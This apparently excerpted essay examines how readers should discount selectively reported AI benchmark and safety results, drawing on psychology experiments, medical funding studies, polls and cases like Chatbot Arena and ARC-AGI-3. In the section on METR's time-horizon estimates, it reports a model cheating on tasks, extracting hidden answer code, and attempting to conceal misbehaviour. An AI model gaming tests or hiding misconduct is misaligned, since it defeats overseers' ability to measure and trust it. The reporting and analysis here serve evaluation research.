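Participants with the best adviser improved significantly whether or not they knew its accuracy, and relied on it to a similar extent in both cases. Those with the worst adviser did significantly worse than they had on their own when they didn't know its accuracy. Knowing its accuracy prevented the drop. The 40% adviser did not significantly help or harm participants in either case.

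Bhattacharya and colleagues asked participants how good they expected the AI to be, and the answers explained the pattern. People who saw no figure assumed that the AI was fairly good, which was too high an expectation for two of the three advisers. The readers of secret numbers were also too generous, but they had failed to see why a reporter might stay silent. Here, nobody had withheld a figure because the adviser was poor, so participants had no hidden motive to detect, and their error came from their initial expectations. Those expectations have probably changed since the study, which used a model released in 2023.

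Some people don't trust an AI when they don't know how accurate it is. Bhattacharya and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which von Schenk and others offered people a lie-detection algorithm without telling them that it was right 67% of the time. Only a minority chose to use it, but those who did almost always accepted its result. An average across such a group would hide these opposite reactions to the missing accuracy figure.

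### Hand-picked examples

Developers often introduce a model with a few impressive examples. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) varied the examples that a representative UK sample of 418 people saw before using an AI for skin lesions. The first group saw no examples, the second saw two predictions in which the AI was particularly confident, the third saw two in which it was particularly unconfident, and the fourth saw one of each. The fifth group also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the AI's answer.

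Each participant then judged 15 cases, rating how much they trusted each prediction and estimating its quality. Participants earned a bonus for accurate quality estimates, so they had no reason to overstate or understate their trust. The researchers compared these ratings with the AI's actual performance on the cases each person saw.

Only the warning about altered images reliably affected how closely the case-by-case ratings matched the AI's performance. Seeing two confident examples made no reliable difference, and neither did seeing none, so participants may have ignored the examples altogether. The result therefore does not establish that hand-picked evidence is harmless. All participants also learned how accurate the system was overall. The researchers chose the confident examples for the AI's confidence, not as a seller's best results, and did not tell participants that they came from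 a larger pool.

The cases people happened to judge explained substantially more of the variation in their ratings than anything they had learned beforehand. Ventura and colleagues note that people in earlier studies also often gave more weight to the accuracy they observed than to the accuracy researchers stated. A customer who can try a coding model for a week may therefore rely less on its published score. Someone reading the results of a test for weapons-related abilities does not have this option, because she cannot safely run such a test herself.

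Even first-hand experience of an AI can be selective. In an experiment on anchoring, the tendency to stick too closely to a first figure, researchers told participants that an AI was 85% accurate and chose 15 practice trials to match. Its real accuracy was 70.8% on its training data and 66.5% on the test data. The blogger Collins objects that the researchers had in effect told participants something false.

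Participants had little chance of noticing the selection. If the AI was right on 13 of the 15 practice trials, a random sample of 15 trials from an AI with 70.8% accuracy would look at least that good about 14% of the time. Participants were told that the AI was 85% accurate, and the practice trials seemed to confirm it. This was real selection, but the researchers used it to create an anchor and did not test whether people would suspect it.

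A fairly chosen example can also mislead. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) examines how people who have seen a model answer one question predict its answers to others. For instance, they may assume that a model that adds two numbers correctly will also manage a similar sum. In one of the paper's examples, a model is better than another on every question but does worse in use because people rely on it for the wrong questions. Readers of a launch page face the same difficulty when they guess a missing score from the scores shown.

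### Warnings and labels

A small study from August 2026 casts some doubt on whether the many caveats in system cards stop readers from trusting the results too much, though it tested disclaimers on advice, not on evaluation results. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) showed 52 people short passages about finance, medicine and AI. Some passages had no disclaimer, while others had one in small type at the end, in bold at the end, or in a banner at the top. Half of the responses concerned passages with persuasive phrases such as "experts recommend".

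Participants rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages were 3.23 for small type, 3.40 for bold and 3.26 for the banner, and the position of the disclaimer had no statistically significant effect. Participants who saw no disclaimer still gave an average rating of 3.12. They were evidently reporting an influence that could not have existed, so these ratings are weak evidence of how much the disclaimers influenced people.

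Todkar also suggests that a disclaimer can backfire by making an AI seem honest. One respondent found the information more believable because the AI appeared to know what it could get wrong. The same could happen when a developer admits a weakness in a system card. But the suggestion is based on written comments, and Todkar reports no comparison of trust in AI passages with and without a disclaimer. Trust in the AI passages averaged 3.84 out of 5, almost the same as for finance (3.85) and lower than for medicine (4.15).

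The warning in the skin lesion study described what could go wrong and showed an example, whereas Todkar's AI disclaimer said only that the information might be inaccurate or incomplete. That added detail may be why the warning had a measurable effect and the disclaimer did not, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

*Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) asked people about simple AI labels that resembled energy ratings and nutrition scores. It found the labels accessible and recommended independent certification to make them more trustworthy. The researchers acknowledge that recruiting through social media probably attracted people who already liked the idea. Favourable opinions of a label are also weaker evidence than decisions people make using it.

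### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to give people an AI safety or capability result and vary what they know about its selection, such as how many tests the developer ran or who chose which result to show. As of October 2026, eight searches of the preprint server arXiv and four of the wider web found none. The search terms covered selective and cherry-picked AI results, the number of tests disclosed, sellers' disclosure of AI performance, benchmark scores, model cards and safety-test disclosure. The searches did not cover PubMed or news archives, so such a study may exist in the medical literature.

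*The Trust Paradox* (2026) interviewed computer science researchers about how they use language model leaderboards, whether it matters to them who makes a claim, and whether they know that small changes to the data can reorder the rankings. Researchers can describe their own scepticism in interviews, but only an experiment can show how much their scepticism changes what they conclude from a score.

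A simple experiment would ask three groups to estimate a model's true level on a benchmark after seeing a score of 70%. Participants would know that the score varies randomly from run to run with a standard deviation of 3 points. The first group would learn that the score comes from the only run, and the second that it is the best of ten. The best of ten runs is on average about 4.6 points above the true level, so participants with no other information about the model should estimate about 70% in the first group and 65% in the second. The third group would see only the score, as most readers of a launch page do. Its estimates would show whether people suspect selection when nobody mentions it.

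## Does it matter who reports the result?

In the experiments with AI products, the accuracy figures came from researchers who had nothing to sell. A reader of a launch page usually knows that the company selling the model also ran the test, and she might trust the same score more if it came from a university. Some of the best evidence on whether expert readers make this distinction comes from medicine, where drug companies pay for many trials of their own products.

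### Doctors and company-funded trials

In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) asked 269 American specialists in internal medicine to judge short summaries of invented trials of invented drugs. As The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* explains, each doctor read three summaries, one each of a high-, medium- and low-quality trial. One summary named a large drug company as the funder, one named the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, and one named no funder. The pairing of funder and quality was random.

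The doctors could tell good trials from bad ones, but they also trusted a trial less when a drug company had paid for it. Compared with trials that named no funder, company-funded trials had odds ratios of 0.63 for the doctors' rating of the trial's rigour, 0.71 for their confidence in the results and 0.68 for their willingness to prescribe the drug. If half of the doctors would prescribe a drug when the summary named no funder, an odds ratio of 0.68 means that about 40% would prescribe it when a drug company had paid. The doctors had the most confidence in NIH-funded trials, according to NEJM Clinician.

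The funder affected the doctors' opinion of a trial's rigour even when the summaries described equally good methods. The doctors may have suspected flaws that a summary wouldn't mention. The summaries of company-funded trials also disclosed that the lead author had a financial tie to the company, so the discount was not for funding alone.

### Doctors who did not know the purpose

*Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians*, a 2012 post on a *New England Journal of Medicine* blog, notes that the doctors knew the trials were invented and that the study was about funding disclosure. Knowing this may have encouraged them to show the scepticism they thought a good doctor should have. Two European teams hid the purpose of their studies, and neither found a clear discount.

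Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, sent Dutch psychiatrists a summary of a trial of an invented antipsychotic. In some versions, a drug company had paid for the trial and the second author was a consultant for the company. The 393 psychiatrists in the analysis rated the summary's credibility from 1 to 10, with an average of 4.64 with company funding and 4.76 without. The margin of error makes a discount of more than about half a point unlikely.

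The psychiatrists were wary of company funding in general. Their agreement averaged 8.0 out of 10 with the statement that a pharmaceutical company can influence study results, and 6.9 with the statement that its funding harms the validity of those results. But those who agreed most strongly were no more likely than the others to doubt the company-funded trial they were shown.

Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, used 75 real trials, all company-funded and favourable to the drug. They removed the names of the drugs and journals and gave each of 354 French general practitioners one summary. A third of the doctors saw no funding information, a third saw the funder's name, and a third also saw which authors worked for the company or had other financial ties to it. Compared with doctors who saw no funding information,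 those who saw only the funder's name were 0.2 points more confident in the conclusion on a scale from 0 to 10, and those who also saw the authors' ties were 0.4 points less confident. Neither difference was statistically significant. The study was too small to detect any but a large effect, and its margin of error allows for a discount of up to 1.3 points when readers saw both the funder and the ties.

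The American doctors may have applied a larger discount because they knew what the researchers were studying. They could also compare three summaries with different funding information, while each European doctor saw only one. Someone who opens a system card will almost certainly notice who wrote it, but someone who reads a score in a news article, where the source is one detail among many, may pay as little attention to the source as the European doctors apparently did.

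### A discount for good news

The Dutch study also varied the result of the trial. In the favourable version, the new drug worked better than olanzapine, a standard treatment, and had very limited side effects. In the unfavourable version, it worked as well as olanzapine but had important side effects. The psychiatrists rated the favourable version less credible (4.29 compared with 5.10), but they were more interested in reading the full article for that version.

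Tijdink and colleagues suggest that the psychiatrists knew favourable results are more likely to be published. If so, these experts were discounting for selection without being prompted. But the claim that a new drug beats a standard treatment with few side effects is also surprising, and readers should be slower to believe it even if researchers publish every trial. The study can't separate the two explanations.

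The funding results give some reason to doubt that the psychiatrists suspected the company of hiding failures. If they had, a favourable result should have lost more credibility when the company paid for the trial, but the discount was about the same whether or not the summary mentioned company funding.

### The same discount for strong and weak studies

Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012) that the doctors in his experiment downgraded company-funded research by a similar amount whether the study was good or bad. He and his colleagues found this worrying. They thought a trial's credibility should depend mainly on its rigour, according to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012), a health law centre at Harvard. The editor who wrote the accompanying editorial, "Believe the Data", also disapproved of the doctors' suspicion.

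Whether the doctors were wrong depends on what the company could have hidden. Suppose a rigorous trial succeeds 90% of the time if the drug works and 5% of the time if it doesn't, while for a weak trial the figures are 60% and 30%, respectively. An undecided reader sees one successful trial. The table shows how confident she should be that the drug works.

| | The company ran one trial | The company ran three and would publish any success | Right discount |
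|---|---|---|---|
| Rigorous trial | 95% | 88% | 7 points |
| Weak trial | 67% | 59% | 8 points |

If the company could run either kind of trial three times in secret, readers should discount both results by nearly the same amount, and the doctors' approach was reasonable. But a large trial is expensive and hard to conceal. If the company ran the rigorous trial only once and the weak one three times, readers should accept the rigorous result as reported and discount only the weak one. Taking 8 points off both would discount the better evidence too much.

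The Incidental Economist also defends the doctors, noting that readers of a summary cannot see withheld data, unpublished failures or ghostwriting. Readers are therefore right to discount company-funded work if these problems are more common there. But examples of misconduct by drug companies do not show how much more common the problems are, or how large the discount should be.

Visible flaws in company-funded trials do not seem to justify discounting their results. *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes*, published by the American Academy of Family Physicians, describes nine papers that compared the risk of bias in company-funded and other trials, based on features such as blinding and loss of patients during follow-up. Four found no difference, and five found less risk of bias in the company-funded trials. Hughes compared 697 company-funded trials with 835 others and recommends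 judging a trial by its methods, not its funder. However, good methods in one trial do not help a reader judge what is in other trials that the company may not have published.

The same reasoning applies to AI results, since a developer can secretly repeat an automated benchmark more easily than an uplift trial. A reader who discounts both equally because the developer ran them probably discounts the uplift trial too much or the benchmark too little.

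### What an outside check should restore

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside auditors should verify AI companies' safety claims. They say research in several industries consistently shows that auditing makes an organisation's claims more credible than self-reporting alone. They cite four works for this, but only two are about how investors perceive assurance: a 2015 article by Cheng, Green and Ko on sustainability figures, and a 2019 article by Holt on internal and external auditors. The other two are a book on the rise of auditing and an article about fear and risk in the audit process. This is a narrow basis for a general claim, and neither investor article is about tests of a technology. Some of the paper's contributors also work for organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in the demand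 for audits.

How much an outside check should restore belief depends on what the outsider checked. In the urn game, a reader who thinks the reporter was equally likely to have drawn one ball or ten should put the probability of the good urn at 0.66 if he reports an A and 0.33 if he reports a B. If a trustworthy outsider confirms that the reporter drew only one ball, her estimates should rise to 0.82 and 0.56. The increase is larger for the moderate result, B (23 points), than for A (16 points), and B now counts in favour of the good urn. If the outsider confirms only that the ball is genuine, her estimates should not change, because nobody in this game can fake a ball.

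An outsider who reruns a developer's benchmark and gets the same score confirms the number, but doesn't show that the developer reported it fairly. The lightest audit that Brundage and colleagues describe would leave much doubt about that, because the auditors largely take the company's statements at face value. Brundage and colleagues expect a more thorough audit to detect cherry-picked results.

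Brundage and colleagues describe an "expectations gap" in financial auditing: the public believes that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while auditors promise only reasonable assurance. If people read AI reports in the same way, a system card's mention of testing by an outside organisation could restore more confidence than it should. The study of AI labels that recommended independent certification did not test whether this happens.

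Outside checks can also fail to restore trust. In 2008, a Chinese company sold baby formula contaminated with the chemical melamine, and thousands of babies went to hospital. Brundage and colleagues report that distrust of Chinese milk lasted for at least a decade. The government's later recalls were a sign that its safety checks were working, but they did not restore trust. The distrust also spread to other producers, which suggests that a scandal at one AI company could make people doubt honest results from its competitors.

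### What people tell pollsters

Some opinion polls about AI testing measure whether people trust an institution, and others measure who people think should do the testing. Neither kind shows whether people believe a particular result less when a company reports it.

Poll results about trust depend on the question. Fathom (2025) found that 56% of Americans trusted independent experts to govern AI, compared with 50% for technology companies and 35% for the federal government. But Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* found more trust in the government than in a company. In June 2026, Verasight asked people whom they trusted more to determine whether a model was safe, in a case involving Anthropic. The government got 30% and Anthropic 14%, while 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Both results could be right, because Fathom asked about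 governing AI in general and Verasight asked about judging one company's model.

Polls about testing arrangements show large majorities for outside testing of several kinds:

- Gallup reported in September 2025 that 72% of Americans wanted independent experts to conduct safety tests. On the separate question of who should make the rules, only 16% said that each company should be allowed to make its own.
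- The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland surveyed 1,202 adults between July 30 and August 7, 2025. Its *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports that 79% favoured a compulsory government-run test for AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as in healthcare or banking.
- Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults on June 18–19, 2026. Its results show 89% support for requiring independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment.
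- The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) describes a May 2026 poll of Republican voters for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. Mandatory testing was the choice of 71%, while 17% preferred voluntary testing by companies and 12% wanted no testing before release.

The wording may have raised some of these figures. The Maryland pollsters compared the proposal to the way "the government requires testing new drugs", which makes it sound familiar and reasonable. Several questions also mentioned no downside. Fathom's *Americans Want Trust, Accountability, and Independent Expertise as AI Guardrails* describes a later survey that asked about verification "even if it slows innovation". Fathom says that people consistently prioritized trust, accountability and independent expertise, but Fathom also promotes independent oversight of AI.

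Trust and policy preferences seem to be related. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed a nationally representative American survey from 2023. People who trusted the government more were more likely to support regulating AI, while those who trusted AI companies more were less likely to support restrictions.

But neither measures how much people discount a result. The Dutch psychiatrists said that company funding harms research, then rated a company-funded trial almost the same as one that didn't mention funding. People may also want independent tests for reasons other than disbelief, such as forcing a company to fix problems before release. In the Verasight poll, 89% also supported requiring companies to publish their own safety test results, which suggests that many people who want outside review still see some value in the companies'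 own reports. Someone who distrusts a company may also believe its score on a public benchmark because others can rerun the test.

### When the developer pays the tester

Readers may have reason to discount an outside evaluator's results too. Brundage and colleagues say that philanthropy and payments from AI companies fund most organisations that assess AI. Even an evaluator that takes no money from these companies usually needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and may worry that it will lose access to the next one if its report is harsh. The developer may also have a say in what the evaluator publishes.

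The problem can be serious in financial auditing. Before the energy company Enron collapsed, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Arthur Andersen therefore had a lot to lose by upsetting Enron, and it sometimes had to audit work it had helped design.

A small chance of this kind of influence should noticeably lower the reader's confidence that a model is safe. Suppose an honest evaluator approves 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones, and the reader initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. After a favourable report, she should be 82% confident that it is safe. If she thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the evaluator would approve anything, she should be only 70% confident. Selection can have a similar effect even when every evaluator is honest. If the developer hires two evaluators who make independent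 errors and publicises one favourable report if it gets any, she should be 73% confident.

The medical experiments are more relevant to paid outside evaluators than to system cards, because a company can pay outside researchers to run a trial. The American doctors' discount suggests that expert readers may also trust a paid AI evaluator's results less, at least when someone points out the payment. The French study comes close to comparing paid outsiders with the company's own staff, because in 77% of its trials the authors with financial ties included company employees. Doctors who saw both the funder and these ties were 0.6 points less confident than those who saw only the funder, as we would expect if readers trusted paid outsiders more than employees, but the difference was not statistically significant.

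A reader should not apply the same discount to criticism. In the example above, an unfavourable report should lower her confidence that the model is safe to 11%. This holds even if she suspects that the evaluator might approve anything, because an evaluator under the developer's influence would not have written that report. If she discounts everything that paid evaluators publish, she will give too little weight to their warnings.

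## How selective published AI results are

How much readers should discount a published AI result depends on how selectively it was reported, regardless of who reported it. Outsiders can count the results developers publish but rarely the ones they leave out, so most evidence of this selection is indirect.

### Safety results for Chinese models

The largest count comes from SemiAnalysis, which reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. According to The Indian Express, SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%. Only nine models, about 1%, had published results by launch.

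SemiAnalysis counted only specific results for a named model. These could come from tests of harmful output, toxicity, privacy, refusals, dangerous capabilities or resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). It did not count general statements that a company had evaluated its model. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. The other 13 presumably came with some disclosure that did not meet the definition.

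The count gives a minor variant the same weight as a flagship model, but the flagships had gaps too. No major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published dangerous-capability tests covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control.

Some test results don't reach the public in a usable form. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT, a Chinese state research institute, released risk ratings in July 2025 for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, and put nine of them at medium risk. CAICT has also found high risks in Chinese models, but it reported most of its results without naming the models, so readers can't tell which ones did badly. An anonymous result would not count under SemiAnalysis's definition.

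The count also helps show how much a missing result should worry a reader. In the earlier model of a developer that may or may not have run a test, the share of developers that publish is 1 − √(1 − *q*), where *q* is the probability of having run it. A share of 3.6% implies *q* is about 7%, so silence should lower the estimate of a model's quality from 0.50 to 0.49. If the companies instead tested every model and stayed quiet because publishing was costly, the estimate would be 0.48. Silence is weak evidence in either case because nearly all the models are silent, so their average can't be far below the average for the whole group.

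That average may still be poor, since a company that doesn't test is less likely to find and fix problems. But a reader has little reason to think worse of a Chinese model with no published results than of other Chinese models. A missing result would matter far more in a country where developers published results for 90% of releases. In the same mathematical model, it should lower the estimate to 0.09.

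### American developers

SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, and nobody else seems to have published one. The Indian Express says only that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports or cards for some of their major launches.

Expert grades are the closest substitute for a measured rate of omission. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, concluded that even the strongest companies lacked independent oversight and that the rest were far behind on basic transparency. The next edition, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), praised Anthropic's transparency as the best in the industry and found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller safety frameworks. These judgments suggest that American developers differ widely, but they don't show how often developers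 omit results.

A single launch page can give a rough idea of how selectively a company reports its results. The tables in OpenAI's post on GPT-6 Astra have 40 rows, 27 of which include a competitor's score. Astra leads in 21 of those, ties in one, and loses to a Claude model in five, so OpenAI did not leave out every defeat. One of the five is Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, on which Astra scored 57.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%.

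The comparison with OpenAI's own previous model looks more selective. Astra beats GPT-5.6 Sol in all 38 rows that have a score for both. But TNW reports that independent tests by the firm Artificial Analysis found Astra had got worse at several tasks, including banking support, scientific programming and long-context reasoning (working with very long inputs). OpenAI's two long-context rows, however, both show large gains.

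Different tests of the same skill can disagree even when nobody selects which results to report. OpenAI also published Artificial Analysis's overall index, on which Astra barely improved (61.2 against 60.9), so a careful reader could have guessed that some of the index's components had fallen. But a reader who treated the 38 improvements as a fair sample would have expected Astra to be better at everything.

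### A collection of 100,000 results

Reuel and colleagues' Evaluation Cards tool gathers about 102,000 results, for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, from leaderboards, testing software and volunteers. Because it collects only published results, it can't count those that developers withheld, but it does show how little a reader can learn about the choices behind a score.

An outsider repeating a test needs to know at least the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, and the maximum length of its answers. For tests of AI agents, the outsider also needs to know the plan and limits the agent worked under. Reuel and colleagues found at least one of these details missing for 96.5% of the scores they examined. No result on an agent benchmark included either the plan or the limits.

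For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, the collection has reports from both the developer and a third party. The third parties supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers supplied none. Without the settings, a reader can't tell whether the developer reported its usual configuration or the best of twenty it tried. But missing settings are not in themselves a sign of selection, because third parties with nothing to sell omit most of them too.

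The collection also gives some idea of how much choice reporters have. Where more than one organisation had reported the same measure for the same model, the scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. In a broader count of all the pairs with more than one reporting party, the share was only 7.2%. Neither figure shows whose score was higher, and the 5% threshold doesn't account for random variation. The disagreements therefore show that a reporter often has different scores available, but not that developers pick the best.

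Nearly all the pairs had only one reporting party, usually not the developer. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks, 12.5% on general ones and 0.8% on safety ones. The low safety figure may not hold for safety testing as a whole, because a collection built largely from leaderboards and standard testing software will mostly contain safety benchmarks that anybody can run. It will miss most uplift trials and red-teaming, where the developer may be the only one able to run the test.

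### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* describes the best-documented case of selection, because Singh and colleagues could see some of the hidden attempts. They collected about 5,800 Chatbot Arena votes between January and March 2025, along with models' answers about their own identity, and traced anonymous models to their makers. They found 27 variants from Meta, ten from Google, one from the small startup Reka, and none from universities. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images, for a total of 43.

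Visitors voted on the variants, which appeared under false names, and the company then decided which one to release. How much the winner gained is disputed. On Chatbot Arena's scale, a model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of their contests. Singh and colleagues' simulation puts the gain at about 100 points for ten variants in their summary of findings, but at about 50 points for 20 variants in their main text. These figures can't both be right, because the best of 20 should beat the best of ten.

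They also tested this on the real leaderboard by entering two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

The leaderboard's operator, Arena, objected that the gap between the identical copies was within the margin of error. That is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, since a company that publishes the higher of two scores benefits from this kind of error. Arena made a stronger objection in its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, which points out that the simulated gain depends entirely on how widely the researchers assumed the variants' scores would spread. Using real voting data, Arena estimated that the best of 50 identical variants would gain only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, enough to win about 52% of contests.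 It added that the gain would shrink towards zero as new visitors voted on the released model.

The two sides' figures are easier to reconcile than they seem, because more votes reduce the noise in a score and so the gain from picking the best of many variants. The margins of error in Cohere's test were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11 if they are 95% intervals. With that much noise, the best of 50 identical variants would score about 24 points too high on average. A reader should therefore take perhaps 10 to 25 points off a new model's score if she thinks its maker tested dozens of variants, and almost nothing once thousands of new votes have come in.

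This correction accounts only for luck, but real variants also differ from one another. Arena argues that helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's job, which is right for a reader who wants to know how much visitors will like the released model. New votes won't help a reader who wants to know how good the model is at other work, because the company chose the variant that did best with Arena's visitors. Private testing also gives a company visitors' questions to train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that this benchmark is a fixed set of 500 questions marked by an AI, so the result may not carry over to its own leaderboard.

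The two sides also disagree about whether the practice was secret. Singh and colleagues call it an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. Arena says it published its rules in March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. Even if the rules were public, readers were not told how many variants were behind a particular score. Willison complained that Arena's first reply did not address the withdrawn scores, which would have helped people judge how well each company was doing.

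Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would label the developer's score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. That would warn readers about the largest cases, but a score from a company that tested ten models would get no label.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

On ARC-AGI-3, readers could see the whole pool of scores. ARC Prize published Astra's results with both harnesses at every level of reasoning effort:

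| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI reported the 99.9% score in the second paragraph of its launch post. It disclosed in a footnote that it had used its own harness, but didn't give the lower score without it. A note under the tables describes every score as "the maximum at any effort". Choosing the best effort setting made little difference to this result, since the six adapter scores average 98.3%, but choosing the harness added 37 points to the best score.

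ARC Prize, by contrast, led with both scores and promised to keep reporting both, with labels. The trade magazine R&D World led with the lower score in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026).

OpenAI had a serious reason to prefer its own harness, which it explained five weeks before the launch. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew past 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to keep working out each game again. With both settings changed to match OpenAI's products, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. A company that announces its preferred method before it publishes a new model's score is harder to accuse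 of picking the method to suit the result, although OpenAI may already have tested Astra in private.

The same article makes the comparison in the launch table harder to defend, because OpenAI knew that its harness had roughly tripled Sol's score on the public games. The table still compares Astra's 99.9% with that harness to Sol's 7.8% without it. It also gives Claude Opus 5 a score of 30.2%, though TNW reports that the model completed every level with a harness built by Nvidia. A reader can reasonably accept 99.9% as Astra's score in OpenAI's own software but should discount its lead over the other models much more heavily.

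### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR had trouble measuring how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could handle. METR usually measures this with the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

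METR (2026) published an estimate for each way of treating the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. METR considered none of the figures a robust measurement, partly because discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the longest tasks. To judge whether Sol was dangerous, METR relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the general trend, and concluded that it was not far beyond the best existing models.

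A company choosing which of these figures to report would pick 270 hours to sell the model's abilities or 11.3 hours to play down its risks, and readers could not correct for both choices with the same fixed discount. Readers of METR's post did not need to discount for selection among the three estimates, because they had all three and knew how they differed, but the test still could not answer the question.

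Both ARC-AGI-3 scores are sound measurements, so a reader can choose the one that fits her purpose. If she chose one of METR's time horizons in the same way, she would be relying on a number that METR itself distrusts.

### Who could have blocked the report

METR's post also shows how results can be selected after an outsider has finished testing. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. METR says in a footnote that both sides understood the review to be about confidential information, and that METR changed none of its conclusions because of it. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on nonpublic information, so METR warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR had published its earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on similar terms.

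The approved post includes much that OpenAI might have preferred to leave out, such as Sol's record cheating rate and attempts to conceal misbehaviour. This is good evidence that the company did not use its review to remove everything unfavourable. It is weaker evidence about unpublished reports, since readers see only the evaluations that passed the review.

A developer could reduce this doubt by committing in advance to let outside evaluators publish whatever they find. A natural place for this commitment would be its safety framework, which sets out how the company will manage severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

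Independent oversight was largely absent from the 12 frameworks studied. Seven scored zero on internal audit, and most of the 12 used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions. Commitments this vague give readers little reason to assume that a critical outside report would appear. However, the scores measure what companies promise in writing, and a company may behave better or worse than its framework requires.

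### Innocent reasons for leaving a result out

Some details are dangerous to publish. While testing Astra on recent software flaws, OpenAI found that the model had discovered and used two previously unknown ones. The company said it was reporting them to the software's maintainers. Describing them in the launch post would have helped attackers.

Test makers also keep questions private because developers may train on public ones, deliberately or by accident, which makes later scores less meaningful. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that the model had already been exposed to the older flaws in the test, so the company built a new version from flaws found between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on the new version. Earlier exposure may explain the gap, though the new flaws may also have been harder to exploit.

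Developers leave out other results to save space or because the numbers aren't useful. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the six models in OpenAI's table all scored between 92.6% and 96.0%. A developer could drop such a test without hiding anything, because it barely separates the models any more. Developers also have trade secrets to protect, and METR thinks it is very reasonable for them to check outside reports for these before publication.

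### Telling innocent omissions from selective ones

Each of these reasons explains only some omissions, so an outsider can often check whether it fits. Danger usually justifies withholding the details of a test, but seldom the score. OpenAI left the two unknown flaws out of its post but still published the 39.0% score. Test security also seldom justifies withholding a score, because the score can be published without the questions, as it is for ARC-AGI-3. Lack of space is a fair excuse on a launch page but a poor one in a system card of several hundred pages. If a developer says a test is saturated, readers can look up earlier models' scores and see whether there was still room to improve, as there was if the previous model got 60%.

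Readers can also compare successive cards from the same company and note which tests disappear. A developer that drops a test for an innocent reason should drop it whether the latest result is good or bad. One dropped test proves little, but if a company repeatedly dropped tests just as rivals overtook it, the pattern would be hard to explain innocently.

Archived copies of a launch page can also reveal choices about what to report. Fortune compared snapshots of the Astra post and found that five figures had changed after publication, according to TNW. Astra's hallucination rate, for instance, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave 98.6% for ARC-AGI-3, which matches the adapter score at maximum effort, while the published post gives 99.9%, the score at high effort.

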